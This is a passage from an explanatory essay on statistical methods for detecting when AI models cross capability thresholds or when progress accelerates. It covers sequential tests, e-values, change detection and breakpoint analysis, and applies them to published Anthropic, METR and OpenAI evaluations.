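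The test can still need many runs. With error rates of 0.1% instead of 5%, it would take about 1,185 runs on average at a true rate of 50%, more than the 945 of a fixed test. Narrowing the zone also adds runs. Telling 48% from 52% with 5% error rates takes about 830 runs on average if the true rate is one of those two.

If the capability threshold is 50%, a zone from 45% to 55% is a poor choice because the test would miss a model exactly at the threshold half the time. With a zone from 40% to 50%, the test would miss that model only 5% of the time, and the average number of runs would stay at about 130. The zone would act as a safety buffer, so models within it would often trigger the rule even though they were below the threshold.

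### Tests that come in batches

Checking after every run is easy with automated tasks. It is much harder in an uplift trial, which measures how much a model helps novices by comparing people who have it with people who don't. Participants take days or weeks to finish, and testers recruit them in groups. A group sequential design lets testers check the results a planned number of times, with stronger evidence required at each check than a single test would require.

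Pocock's design uses the same significance level at every look, while O'Brien and Fleming's starts with an extremely strict level and relaxes it. Both can be written in terms of z, the observed difference divided by its standard error. Pocock's design stops if z reaches a constant c at any look. O'Brien and Fleming's stops at look k of K if z reaches c√(K/k), with a different value of c. For five looks, c is about 2.41 for Pocock's design and 2.04 for O'Brien and Fleming's. *Sequential methods and trial protocols* gives the corresponding significance levels, which keep the overall error at 5%.

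| Look | Pocock | O'Brien–Fleming |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1.58% | 0.0005% |
| 2 | 1.58% | 0.13% |
| 3 | 1.58% | 0.85% |
| 4 | 1.58% | 2.28% |
| 5 | 1.58% | 4.17% |

Pocock illustrated his rule with a comparison of two drug combinations for lymphoma. At the fifth and last look, 23 of 67 patients had responded to one and 31 of 59 to the other, which gives a p-value of about 3.9%. That would have been significant in a trial with a single look, but his rule required a value below 1.58%, so Pocock called the result interesting but inconclusive. The same data would have been significant, by a small margin, under O'Brien and Fleming's design, so investigators have to choose the design before they see the data.

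The designs also differ in how many participants they need. For three looks and a 90% chance of detecting the planned effect, Pocock's design needs up to 15% more participants than a fixed trial, but 28% fewer on average if the effect is as large as planned. O'Brien and Fleming's design needs at most 2% more, and 20% fewer on average if the effect is as large as planned. In an uplift trial, a significant result means that the model helps novices do something dangerous, so Pocock's design seems better suited because it gives an earlier warning. Neither design lets testers clear a model early unless they add a second boundary for small effects.

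Both designs require the schedule of looks to be known in advance. Lan and DeMets removed this restriction with a spending function, which sets how much of the 5% the testers may have used once they have collected a given share of the planned data. The testers can then add a look and calculate its boundary at that point. But the decision to look should not depend on the results so far.

Early stopping exaggerates the effect here too. In a simulation of trials with ten looks and a true effect of 0.35 standard deviations, the average estimate among trials with a significant effect was 0.53. A developer that stopped an uplift trial early and published the unadjusted estimate would probably overstate how much its model helps.

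Pocock warned that investigators who keep seeing interim results may change how they behave, and he recommended some secrecy. In his survey, 33 of 40 cancer trials had examined interim results, but of the 38 with a response about stopping rules, 22 had no such rules. Drug trials now commonly leave interim looks to a separate monitoring committee. An AI developer could do the same, so that the people running the evaluation don't know the interim results.

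### Betting against a hypothesis

Group sequential designs still require a plan, but e-values let testers stop at any time, for any reason. An e-value is a quantity that is never negative and averages at most 1 if the null hypothesis is true. Ramdas and colleagues explain it as the winnings of a gambler who starts with one unit of money and bets against the hypothesis at fair odds. If the hypothesis is true, no betting strategy makes money on average, so large winnings are evidence against it.

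Suppose the null hypothesis is that a model passes at least half of all tasks. Before each run, the gambler bets a fixed share of their current money on failure at even odds. With a 20% stake, a failure multiplies the money by 1.2 and a pass multiplies it by 0.8. The table shows three gamblers betting on the same six runs.

| Run | Result | 20% stake | 60% stake | 100% stake |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
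| 1 | Fail | 1.20 | 1.60 | 2 |
| 2 | Fail | 1.44 | 2.56 | 4 |
| 3 | Pass | 1.15 | 1.02 | 0 |
| 4 | Fail | 1.38 | 1.64 | 0 |
| 5 | Fail | 1.66 | 2.62 | 0 |
| 6 | Fail | 1.99 | 4.19 | 0 |

Ville's inequality shows how much money is enough. If Eₜ is the gambler's money after t runs and the null hypothesis is true, then

P(Eₜ ≥ 1/α at any time t) ≤ α

To prove this, note that if the gambler stops on reaching 1/α, the average amount at the end is still at most 1, so the chance of ending with 1/α is at most α. For an error of 5%, testers reject the hypothesis when the money reaches 20. The 60% gambler would get there after four more failures in a row, and the 20% gambler after 13.

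All three gamblers have the same protection against error, but the size of the stake affects how fast they can win. If the true pass rate is p, the best stake is 1 − 2p. For a model that passes 40% of tasks, the best stake is 20%, and the gambler reaches 20 after about 150 runs on average. With a 60% stake, the gambler would lose money in the long run and would probably never reach 20.

The amounts from successive tests also multiply. If a developer stops with 4 units and an outside tester continues with new tasks, the tester only needs to multiply the money by another 5 to reach 20. With conventional tests, deciding to continue after seeing the developer's result would already have raised the error rate.

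A confidence sequence extends the idea to estimation. A gambler bets against every possible pass rate at once, and the sequence keeps the rates against which the winnings are still below 20. *Efficient Sequential Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Hsu and Shekhar, 2026) states the guarantee: the chance that the interval ever excludes the true rate is at most α. An ordinary confidence interval has this guarantee for only one number of runs, chosen beforehand. The stronger guarantee requires a wider interval. After 50 passes in 100 runs, the ordinary 95% interval goes from about 40% to 60%, while a confidence sequence based on bets spread evenly over all rates goes from about 34% to 66%.

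### What the freedom to stop costs

Wald's test is a pair of bets. One gambler bets against a pass rate of 45%, with stakes suited to a true rate of 55%, and a second bets against 55%, with stakes suited to 45%. The first has 20 units when passes outnumber failures by 15, and the second has 20 when failures outnumber passes by 15. The test needs more trials when the testers are less willing to name rates in advance. The figures below are for ruling out a 55% pass rate, with a 5% error rate, when the true rate is 45%.

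| Method | Average runs | What testers must fix in advance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fixed test | 268 | The rates and the number of runs |
| Wald's test | 136 | Both rates |
| Single bet against 55%, suited to 45% | 150 | Both rates |
| Bets spread evenly over all rates | About 250 | Only the error rate |

The single bet can clear a model but can never trigger the rule. The evenly spread bets save few runs compared with the fixed test, but they would also work for a line at 30% or 70%, and they need far fewer runs when the true rate is far from the line.

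Another approach lets testers stop a fixed test early. *Anytime Validity is Free* (2025) shows that they can keep the original test as the last step and, after every run, calculate the chance that it will end in rejection if the null hypothesis is true. Suppose a 268-run test is meant to rule out a 55% pass rate, and the model has passed 94 of the first 210 tasks. Even if it had a 55% chance of passing each remaining task, the full test would clear it about 98% of the time, so there is little reason to finish. Holmes and Walker (2026), in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, turn the same calculation into a stopping rule that works for any fixed test. This suits a developer that already has an approved fixed test, although Wald's test would usually stop earlier.

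### Uses in AI evaluation

Several groups applied these methods to AI in 2026. Bukkapatnam and Karuturi's savings of up to 40% came from a version of Wald's test. *AgentAssay* (2026) uses Wald's test to check whether an AI agent that used to pass 90% of its tasks has fallen to 80%. It reports that the test needs an average of about 52 runs if the agent is unchanged and 34 if it has got worse, compared with 109 for a fixed test. The figure of 34 must be too low, because Coad proves a lower bound under which any test with the stated error rates needs an average of at least about 54 runs at an 80% pass rate. The test really saves about half the runs, whether or not the agent has got worse.

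*Knowing When to Stop* (Pilditch, 2026) describes optstop, a tool from the UK AI Security Institute that instead stops testing when the score's interval is narrower than a width the user has chosen. Pilditch tried it with a width of 5 percentage points in nine settings, each with about 200 tasks and ten runs per task. It would have cut 57% to 97% of the runs while changing the scores by an average of 0.006 on a scale from 0 to 1. Many runs could be cut because repeated runs of one task add little information, and Pilditch expects smaller savings from designs with fewer runs.

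How precise an estimate needs to be depends on how close the model is to the threshold. A model that passes 20% of tasks needs fewer than 20 runs on average to rule out a 50% rate, so continuing until the interval is 5 points wide would waste runs. For a model just below the threshold, the same interval might be too wide to settle the question. When the success rate is near zero, stopping early is risky because a few failures can produce a narrow interval before a rare success appears. Optstop therefore treats the interval as five times wider when the estimated success rate is below 1%.

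Pilditch defends early stopping with the Bayesian argument that conclusions drawn from a prior and the data do not depend on why the testers stopped. This is a good argument about what a tester with a sound prior should believe, but it does not limit how often a stopping rule will clear dangerous models. In one of Pilditch's simulations, intervals that should have contained the true value 94% of the time did so only about 80% of the time. A developer that has promised a maximum rate of missed crossings would need a test designed to control that rate.

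#### Searching for a weakness

Experts who probe a model choose each new case based on the last, so their results are not a random sample. Zhou, Vossler and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive auditing of AI systems with anytime-valid guarantees*, use betting to draw conclusions from such searches. Their auditor looks for a type of case on which an AI system performs worse than a set standard. One bet is against the hypothesis that no such weakness exists, and another is against the hypothesis that the auditor's strategy will find one.

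In simulations with 100 repetitions per setting, an auditor that knew where the weakness was could establish that it existed after 15 to 25 cases. But Zhou and colleagues prove that no valid procedure can reliably declare the audit passed before the auditor has used the whole agreed budget, because a clever auditor might still find a weakness. They also found that weak auditors often passed systems that had real weaknesses. The same should hold for experts looking for a dangerous task that a model can do. They can stop as soon as they have enough successes, but if they find nothing, they have to complete the whole search, and the result still depends on their skill.

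#### Stopping an agent partway through a task

Testers can also save money by stopping a single run early when it seems likely to fail. An agent may take dozens of steps, and a second AI model, called a verifier, can score each step for how likely the run is to succeed. *E-valuator* (Sadhuka, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) turns these scores into a rule for when to stop. A false alarm here means stopping a run that would have succeeded.

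E-valuator uses a group of runs with known outcomes to estimate, at each step, how much more likely the scores so far are for a failing run than for a successful one. If this ratio were exact, Ville's inequality would give a threshold for it. Because the ratio is an estimate, Sadhuka and colleagues record the highest ratio that each successful run in a second group reached, and choose a threshold that few successful runs should exceed.

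They tested the method on six sets of mathematics and general questions with three agents, using 20% of the data for calibration and repeating the split 50 times. It kept false alarms within the chosen limit on all six. These are the results with a 40% false alarm limit on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several facts.

| Rule | Successful runs stopped | Failing runs caught |
| --- | --- | --- |
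| E-valuator | 31% | 78% |
| Verifier's raw scores | 60% | 84% |
| Variant of Ville's line with estimated ratios | 41% | 84% |
| Raw scores with a calibrated line | 12% | 36% |

A 40% limit would be far too loose for most safety decisions, but a stricter limit needs more calibration data. With the split that Sadhuka and colleagues use, a 5% limit requires at least 116 successful runs just to set the line. A developer may not have that many on a dangerous task that models have only begun to solve.

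Abandoning runs also lowers the score. On a set of mathematics problems, E-valuator used 84% of the original tokens (the units of text a model produces), but accuracy fell from 57% to 49%. In a dangerous-capability test, each stopped run that would have succeeded would count as a failure, making the model look safer. A rule allowed to stop up to 5% of successful runs could reduce a true pass rate of 50% to a measured 47.5%. Saving money may justify this error, but evaluators should then lower the trigger score to allow for it.

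### What breaks the guarantees

All these methods assume that the order of the results carries no information, or that the bets account for any it does carry. Tasks sorted from easy to hard badly violate this assumption. A model that passes the first 15 easy tasks would trigger Wald's rule, even if it would fail most of the others. Shuffling the tasks solves this, but Pilditch notes that the software he built optstop for does not shuffle by default.

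The test also becomes less reliable when testers count related tasks separately. Suppose tasks come in families of five that a model always passes or fails together. Passes could then lead failures by 15 after only three families. A model with a true pass rate of 45% would trigger the rule 35% of the time instead of 5%, and the test would stop after about 44 runs on average. *Martingale Doppelgänger-Eval* recommends betting on whole independent blocks of results instead of single results, which here would mean treating each family as one observation.

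Improving elicitation partway through a test changes what the test measures. Suppose a model passes 45% of tasks in the first 100 runs, then 55% after testers improve its tools. By the time the tools improve, there is a 43% chance that Wald's test has already cleared the model. If the test is still running, failures will probably outnumber passes, and the old results will delay the trigger. Testers should start a new test after a major improvement. They also need to limit the number of new tests, since each one brings another chance of clearing a model by luck.

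With a single bet, the 5% error limit holds only for the line that the testers chose beforehand. It no longer applies if they look at the results and then pick the line that the model clears most easily. A confidence sequence lets them choose the line later, because it covers every pass rate at once. If its interval goes from 34% to 66%, the guarantee covers the claim that the model passes fewer than 70% of tasks, even if somebody chose 70% after seeing the results. But a developer that sets its capability threshold at 70% because the model came in below that still has no evidence that a model at 69% is safe.

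## Detecting a crossing or an acceleration across successive models

Wald's test uses only the results of the model being tested, but a developer that has tested a series of models can also use the earlier scores to judge the latest one. Change detection finds the point at which a series starts to behave differently, so it suits a sudden acceleration, or a dangerous task that every model failed until recently. But when capability rises through a threshold at its usual pace, the behaviour of the series doesn't change. To detect that kind of crossing, a developer needs a running estimate of current capability.

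### Two rules for detecting a change

The British statistician E. S. Page introduced the best-known method, the CUSUM (cumulative sum), in 1954, with factory inspection in mind. Let xₙ be the nth result, measured in standard deviations above its expected level. To detect a lasting rise of δ standard deviations, the inspector keeps a running total

Sₙ = max(0, Sₙ₋₁ + xₙ − δ/2), starting from S₀ = 0

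and raises an alarm when it reaches a line h. The total grows when results are closer to the raised level than to the old one. It can never fall below zero, so a long run of ordinary results does not build up credit that would hide a later change. The CUSUM is in effect Wald's test for a rise, restarted each time the evidence favours no change.

Albert Shiryaev, a Soviet mathematician, took a Bayesian approach in the early 1960s. He assumed that a change has a fixed chance p of happening before each check, and calculated the probability πₙ that it has already happened:

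qₙ = πₙ₋₁ + (1 − πₙ₋₁)p

πₙ = qₙLₙ / (qₙLₙ + 1 − qₙ)

Here Lₙ is the likelihood ratio of the latest result under a change versus no change. For normal errors, it equals e^(δxₙ − δ²/2). The rule signals a change when πₙ reaches a chosen level. If the assumptions about p and δ are right, no other rule with the same chance of a false alarm has a shorter average delay.

The table applies both methods to seven invented results, with δ = 1.

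| Check | Result | CUSUM total | Probability of a change, p = 5% | Probability of a change, p = 1% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.3 | 0 | 4% | 1% |
| 2 | −0.8 | 0 | 3% | 1% |
| 3 | 1.1 | 0.6 | 13% | 3% |
| 4 | 0.9 | 1.0 | 24% | 5% |
| 5 | 1.6 | 2.1 | 53% | 17% |
| 6 | 0.7 | 2.3 | 60% | 21% |
| 7 | 1.4 | 3.2 | 80% | 40% |

None of these results is remarkable by itself, but five fairly high ones in a row push the CUSUM past 2.84, the threshold that gives one false alarm per 100 checks on average. Shiryaev's probability is easier to interpret, but it depends heavily on p. Two people who agree about every score could reach probabilities of 80% and 40% because they started with different assumptions about how often progress changes.

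### How long detection takes

Each change-detection rule trades its average run length, meaning the average number of checks before a false alarm, against its detection delay. In 1971 Gary Lorden showed how good this trade can be. If false alarms come once in A checks on average, then for large A the shortest possible delay, in the worst case, is about

2 ln(A) / δ²

George Moustakides proved in 1986 that the CUSUM achieves the shortest worst-case delay for any run length, not only for long ones.

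With A = 100, Lorden's formula gives a delay of about nine checks for a shift of one standard deviation and two or three checks for a shift of two standard deviations. The formula overestimates the delay for small shifts when A is only 100. The second row below comes from a direct calculation, and the third is for a rule that uses only the latest score.

| Average checks to detect a shift, with one false alarm per 100 checks | Shift of 1 | Shift of 2 |
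| --- | --- | --- |
| Lorden's formula | 9.2 | 2.3 |
| CUSUM designed for that shift | 6 | 2.3 |
| Latest score only | 10.8 | 2.7 |

Accumulating evidence nearly halves the delay for small shifts but makes little difference for large ones, which one or two scores reveal anyway.

Methods designed for production lines are slow when applied to successive AI models. If a developer checks a new model every two months, six checks take a year and 100 take nearly 17 years. A developer would probably accept more frequent false alarms in return for faster detection. With one false alarm per 20 checks, or about one every three years, the CUSUM detects a shift of one standard deviation in three or four checks. Even with an average of 100 checks between false alarms, the first comes within twelve checks about one time in ten.

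### Pooling scores to detect a crossing

A developer can estimate current capability by combining the two equations given at the start, one for how capability changes and one for the error in scores. The standard method is the Kalman filter, which Rudolf Kálmán published in 1960. It predicts each model's capability from its predecessors, then moves the prediction part of the way towards that model's score.

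Let mᵢ be the estimate after Model i, Vᵢ its variance, d the drift, q the standard deviation of uneven progress per model, and s that of the random error in a score. Then

V′ = Vᵢ₋₁ + q²

K = V′ / (V′ + s²)

mᵢ = (mᵢ₋₁ + d) + K(Xᵢ − mᵢ₋₁ − d)

Vᵢ = (1 − K)V′

The weight K is large when the prediction is uncertain and small when the score is noisy. The probability that Model i has reached the threshold c is Φ((mᵢ − c)/√Vᵢ).

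In the invented example, d is 4, q is 2, s is 4 and c is 50. Team A's estimate after Model 4 is 42.2, so it expects Model 5 to be at about 46.2. Model 5 scores 52. K is about 0.40, so the estimate rises to 48.5, with a standard deviation of 2.5. This gives a 28% chance that Model 5 has reached the threshold. The table gives both teams' results, assuming no prior information about Model 1.

| Model | True capability | Team A's score | Team A's probability of a crossing | Team B's score | Team B's probability of a crossing |
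| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 42 | 44 | 0.1% | 37 | under 0.1% |
| 5 | 45 | 52 | 28% | 46 | 3% |
| 6 | 51 | 47 | 56% | 48 | 32% |
| 7 | 53 | 59 | 99% | 47 | 59% |
| 8 | 58 | 59 | over 99.9% | 60 | 99.6% |

A rule that fires when the probability of a crossing reaches 50% would fire for Team A at Model 6, the true crossing, and for Team B at Model 7. The one-line rule fired at Model 5 for Team A and Model 8 for Team B. Team A's probability rises at Model 6 even though its score falls from 52 to 47, because the team expects each model to be better than the last. A developer that presumed danger could lower the trigger to 25%, which would detect Team B's crossing on time but cause a false trigger for Team A one model early.

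The improvement assumes that the team knows the drift. Suppose true progress doubled to 8 points per model while the filter was still set to 4. The estimates would eventually lag about 6 points behind, so the rule would trigger late just when progress was fastest. Estimating the drift as well lets the filter adapt, but makes every estimate less certain. Pooling scores also can't remove an error they all share. If weak elicitation lowered every score by 6 points, the filter would eventually give an estimate that was 6 points too low, with little stated uncertainty.

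### Thresholds on the rate of progress

A capability threshold can also be set on how fast models improve, as with Anthropic's threshold at double the usual rate of progress. Errors are larger for a rate because it is calculated from differences between scores, and dividing a small error in a difference by a short period gives a large error in the annual rate.

Suppose the old pace on the ECI was 14 points a year, the true pace has doubled to 28, and developers release a frontier model every two months. Suppose also that scores scatter around the trend by 1.2 points, as they did for Epoch's record-setting models.

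| Models on the new trend | Period covered | Standard error of the slope | 95% range for the measured ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 2 months | 10.2 points a year | 0.6 to 3.4 |
| 3 | 4 months | 5.1 | 1.3 to 2.7 |
| 4 | 6 months | 3.2 | 1.5 to 2.5 |
| 7 | 12 months | 1.4 | 1.8 to 2.2 |

With two models, a doubling of the pace could look like anything from a slowdown to a tripling. That range is too narrow, because it treats the old slope as exactly known and all errors as independent.

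An acceleration is much easier to notice than to measure. After two months at the doubled pace, a model would be 2.3 points above the old line, nearly twice the usual scatter. After four months, the gap would be almost four times the scatter. A CUSUM on the deviations would probably fire at the second model. By then, the developer would have good evidence that something had changed but could not say whether the new rate was 1.5 or 2.5 times the old one, and so could not tell whether it had crossed a threshold set at twice the old rate.

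The shape of the scale can also produce a bend in the trend. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely rises in the range from 2 to 30 minutes, so a model series that improved steadily would appear to speed up while its time horizon was in that range, then slow down again.

### Claude Mythos Preview and the choice of breakpoint

Anthropic measures its progress with AECI, its own version of the ECI, which uses both internal and public benchmarks. In the April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic reported that the model's gains were above the previous trend. It expressed this as a slope ratio, the slope after a chosen breakpoint divided by the slope before it.

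| Breakpoint | Slope before | Slope after | Ratio |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 15.5 points a year | 28.8 | 1.86 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 15.7 | 67.4 | 4.3 |

Anthropic's slope slightly less than doubles at the earlier breakpoint and far more than doubles at the later one. But Mythos Preview is the only frontier model after the later breakpoint, so the second line can pass exactly through its score whether that score reflects a new trend, a one-off jump or luck. Because Mythos Preview came out only two months after Opus 4.6, each point of error in its score would change the later slope by about 6 points a year and the ratio of the later slope to the earlier one by about 0.4.

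Anthropic concluded that the model had not crossed its automated-research threshold, because it could attribute the gains to human research rather than AI's help. It held this conclusion "with less confidence than for any prior model". It did not publish the details behind the attribution, so outsiders could roughly check the slope but not its cause. METR (2026) had also criticized Anthropic's earlier evidence on causes. In a May review of the February Risk Report, METR judged that the report's staff survey provided little evidence about the overall risk, because of its small sample, coarse questions and framing. METR's own research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such surveys.

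Nine days after Mythos Preview, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.7, which was about 1 point above the pre-Mythos line, within the error bars. Mythos Preview was 5.8 points above the same line, or about five months of progress at the old pace.

Opus 4.7's result makes a general acceleration in the spring less likely, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use, which suggests a much larger model. If its size caused the jump, we would expect a smaller model like Opus 4.7 to be near the old line. Opus 4.7 also came too soon after Mythos Preview to have benefited much from its help with research. Opus 4.7 did not beat Mythos Preview's score, so it did not count towards Anthropic's frontier and the slope ratio stayed the same.

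The baseline slope, measured up to Opus 4.6, also fell from 15.7 to about 13.6 points a year in the Opus 4.7 analysis, presumably because the scale or the set of models had changed. If the later slope had stayed the same, the lower baseline would have raised the ratio by 15%.

#### Why a chosen breakpoint needs a stricter test

If analysts choose a breakpoint before seeing the data, they can use an ordinary significance test and conclude at the 5% level that the slope has changed if the slopes before and after it differ by more than about 1.96 standard errors, or somewhat more when there are few models. If they instead put the breakpoint where the chart seems to bend most sharply, they have in effect tried every possible date and kept the most favourable, which is the same problem as reporting the best of many runs.

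The Bonferroni correction for eight possible breakpoints raises the required difference to about 2.7 standard errors. For a long series that could break anywhere in its middle 70%, the critical value Donald Andrews published in 1993 is just under 3. Andrews left out the ends because a break close to the end leaves too few points to estimate a new slope. But developers most want to know about breaks near the end, since an acceleration matters most when it has just begun.

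Another approach, cross-validation, judges each candidate curve by how well it predicts data that were not used to fit it. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) used it to compare straight lines with alternatives such as a hyperbola on four measures of capability, and found strong evidence of acceleration, driven by reasoning models, in three of the four. Cross-validation penalizes a curve that bends only to fit one outlier. But it can't establish a bend until there are enough models on both sides of it, and reasoning models had been out for well over a year by the time of this analysis.

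### The bend in OpenAI's training losses

In November 2026 OpenAI published the pretraining loss of 13 models it had trained since GPT-3.5. It calculated the loss on a fixed set of text from its own codebase that it had kept out of training. A lower loss means the model predicts that text better.

Writing for METR, Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026) fitted two connected straight lines to these results in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. On the fitted lines, the loss falls by about 0.12 in nine months at the new pace, compared with 0.07 over the previous three years or so. The fit excludes an unreleased internal model that OpenAI also reported.

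The ratio of seven is large partly because the old slope was small. If the true old slope had been 0.03 instead of 0.022, the ratio would be about 5. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, warns that the figures may not correct for a change of tokenizer, the program that cuts text into pieces, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. Larger pieces are harder to predict, so an uncorrected change would have hidden some of the progress around 2024 and made the old slope too shallow. This would inflate the ratio but would not create a bend in 2026. The held-out text is also a small sample, as OpenAI acknowledges, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the whole shape might be an artefact of measurement. Mowshowitz doubts this but considers it possible.

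The series also contains an earlier false start, GPT-4.5. An analyst who drew a new trend through this unusually large model in early 2025 would have been wrong, because its successors did not match its loss for most of the following year. Mowshowitz notes that GPT-4.5 had about the same loss as GPT-5.5, although OpenAI released it more than a year earlier. GPT-5.2, which came between them, was close to the level of GPT-4 from 2023.

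Even if the 2026 bend is real, it need not come from AI speeding up research. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, suggests that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of accumulated human research at once, with plenty of computing power ready. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, had described the model that came out around the time of the bend as two years of research coming to fruition. If gw is right, the steep fall should end once OpenAI has caught up. gw calls this explanation the null hypothesis to beat, without claiming that it is definitely true.

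The capability indices do not bend in the same way. METR offered a possible reason on 5 December, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026). Models differ in how well they use additional output, such as long reasoning before an answer, and the benchmarks behind the indices measure this ability while loss does not. METR calls this explanation a hypothesis and published it in a note that it reviewed less thoroughly than its usual reports.

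The explanation fits Mowshowitz's observation that OpenAI's models improved greatly from 2023 to late 2025 with almost no change in loss, because the gains came from later training and reasoning. A trigger based on loss would have missed those gains, and it would fire now although the indices show no comparable break. Kaplan published Anthropic's loss curve on 4 December, so a second company's losses can now be compared with its index scores.

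### METR's assessment of acceleration at Anthropic

METR's assessment, published on 5 November, addressed the rate of progress and its cause. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR's team, equivalent to about two and a half full-time staff, worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks. The team held about fifteen interviews and reviewed internal data on benchmarks, computing power, staffing and AI use.

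METR estimated that AECI scores had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had from March 2024 to October 2025. Other choices in the analysis led to different estimates.

| Estimate | Ratio of new pace to old |
| --- | --- |
| Central estimate for Anthropic's models | 1.9 |
| 95% confidence interval | 1.5 to 2.8 |
| Range across alternative analyses | 1.1 to 2.9 |
| Estimate with all developers' models | 1.4 |
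| METR's overall judgement | About 2, with 1.3 or 3 unsurprising |

This interval is more than three times as wide as the idealized one for seven models over a year. The alternative analyses extend the range mostly downwards, and the statistical interval does not account for them. METR gives two possible reasons why the figure is lower when all developers are included. Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, which would make its recent progress look faster, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies'.

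The policy's threshold of double the earlier rate lies well inside this interval. If we treat the interval as a rough probability distribution, the chance that the true ratio exceeds 2 is about 40%. With the same relative uncertainty, a rule that required the whole interval to be above 2 would trigger only at an estimate of about 2.5, while one that required only the top of the interval to reach 2 would trigger at about 1.4. If the indicator behind METR's August figure of 1.97 was about as noisy as the index, that figure was only a tenth of a standard error below 2.

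The comparison with the policy is also inexact. METR measured progress on well-specified tasks, whereas the policy compares progress in aggregate capabilities with the fastest extended progress Anthropic has seen without much help from AI. Cotra thought the evidence was enough to say that Anthropic had crossed the line. Someone who gave more weight to the estimate of 1.4 could reasonably disagree.

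#### A jump, a new slope or both

Part of the dispute is whether the trend jumped once or became steeper. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the public models alone fit a single jump at Mythos Preview with no change in slope. The unreleased models that METR included are hard to explain that way, and they raised the estimate from about 1.7, in an earlier Anthropic system card, to about 1.9.

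dprkay (2026), in *dprkay's Shortform*, redrew METR's chart and found that a jump at Mythos Preview followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one also matches the data quite well. dprkay also suspects that two of the unreleased models are early versions of public ones. If so, they share much of their error with those models, and counting them as separate evidence makes the trend look more certain than it is.

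Telling these explanations apart would take months. If the old pace was about 15 points a year, a doubled slope and a return to the old slope differ by 7.5 points after six months, which is several times the error in a score. A doubled slope and one 1.63 times the old slope differ by less than 3 points by then, so distinguishing them would probably take a year.

#### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

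METR guessed that AI accounts for a majority of the current acceleration, perhaps 80%, but called this substantially uncertain. It thought other factors had probably contributed to the speed-up in late 2025. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR was confident that faster growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration. Anthropic redacted most of METR's key evidence to avoid helping other developers, so readers have to rely on METR's judgement more for the cause than for the slope.

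Cotra tested whether a doubling in the pace of progress was plausible by working out how much faster Anthropic's researchers would have to work. Capability depends on both computing power and methods, so if only the methods improve faster, they must improve about two to three times as fast to double the overall pace. Researchers also need computing power for experiments. If labour and experiments matter equally, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in methods, or about four to nine times. Good ideas also get harder to find as research advances, so Cotra estimates that the required speed-up in labour is roughly ten times. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelve times.

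The agreement is encouraging but doesn't prove much. In April, when staff reported a speed-up of about four times, Anthropic estimated that doubling progress would take a speed-up of about forty times. By that conversion, a speed-up of twelve times would still be far too little. Survey answers can't show that the threshold has been crossed while reasonable conversions differ by a factor of four.

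nostalgebraist, in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), offers a different explanation. The whole industry's ECI trend roughly doubled in slope in 2024, but the change came from OpenAI, which had just introduced reasoning models. Anthropic's models showed no such break until late 2025, when their slope also roughly doubled. Each company therefore had a single doubling, at a different time. nostalgebraist asks why the second should not be the same one-off gain from large-scale reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward), arriving later at Anthropic. Nobody attributed the first break to AI agents, which were not yet good enough to help much.

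This explanation accounts for the timing and size of the break without assuming any feedback from AI to research. It also fits METR's view that other factors mattered in late 2025, but conflicts with METR's view of why progress is still fast now. Most of the evidence that could settle the disagreement is redacted.

### Acting on an early bend or waiting

Early bends have often been misleading, which is the main reason to wait. GPT-4.5 was far ahead of the models that followed it, and Opus 4.7 was back near the old line within days of Mythos Preview. In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd examined several other signs, including revenue and the price of computing power. He concluded that AI had made researchers noticeably more productive, but probably not enough to cause a large acceleration. It is sensible to use such varied measures because they do not share the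 errors of a benchmark index, but each additional measure gives analysts another chance to find a bend by luck.

More models would also make the estimate more precise. In the idealized example, using seven models instead of four reduces the standard error of the slope from 3.2 points a year to 1.4. A developer that acts on the first bend in the trend may impose a costly halt because it trained one unusually large model.

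One reason to act early is that models keep improving while evidence accumulates. At two-month intervals, waiting for three more models takes six months. If Anthropic's pace really has doubled, its models would gain as much in that time as they once did in a year. Outsiders would wait longer, since the unreleased models that reveal the change reach them late or not at all.

An estimate based on a year of data can also understate the current pace. If Anthropic's pace had risen evenly from its old level in October 2025, an average of 1.9 over the year would mean a pace of about 2.8 by the end. But if much of the year's gain came from one jump, the current pace is below 1.9 and the estimate overstates it.

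I think the case for acting is stronger for an acceleration than for an ordinary crossing, because an acceleration caused by AI could reinforce itself. Cotra argues that faster research produces better AI, which speeds up research again, and Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. But nostalgebraist's account implies that progress should stay roughly linear at its new pace. The index would be slow to show who is right. If the pace rose steadily from double to triple the old rate over six months, scores after four months would be less than 2 points higher than if the pace had stayed at double. That difference is about the size of the error in a single score.

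## Choosing the measure, buffer, schedule and confirmation rule

A developer that sees a score near a threshold, or an early bend in a trend, has to decide what to do before it can know whether the threshold has been crossed or the trend has changed. How much evidence it should wait for depends on how much harm each kind of mistake would do.

### Weighing the two errors

Let q be the probability, given all the evidence, that a model has reached the capability threshold. Let L_F be the loss from a false trigger and L_M the loss from a missed crossing, each compared with making the right decision. A developer that acts has an expected loss of (1 − q)L_F, and one that doesn't has an expected loss of qL_M. Acting is therefore better when

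q > L_F / (L_F + L_M)

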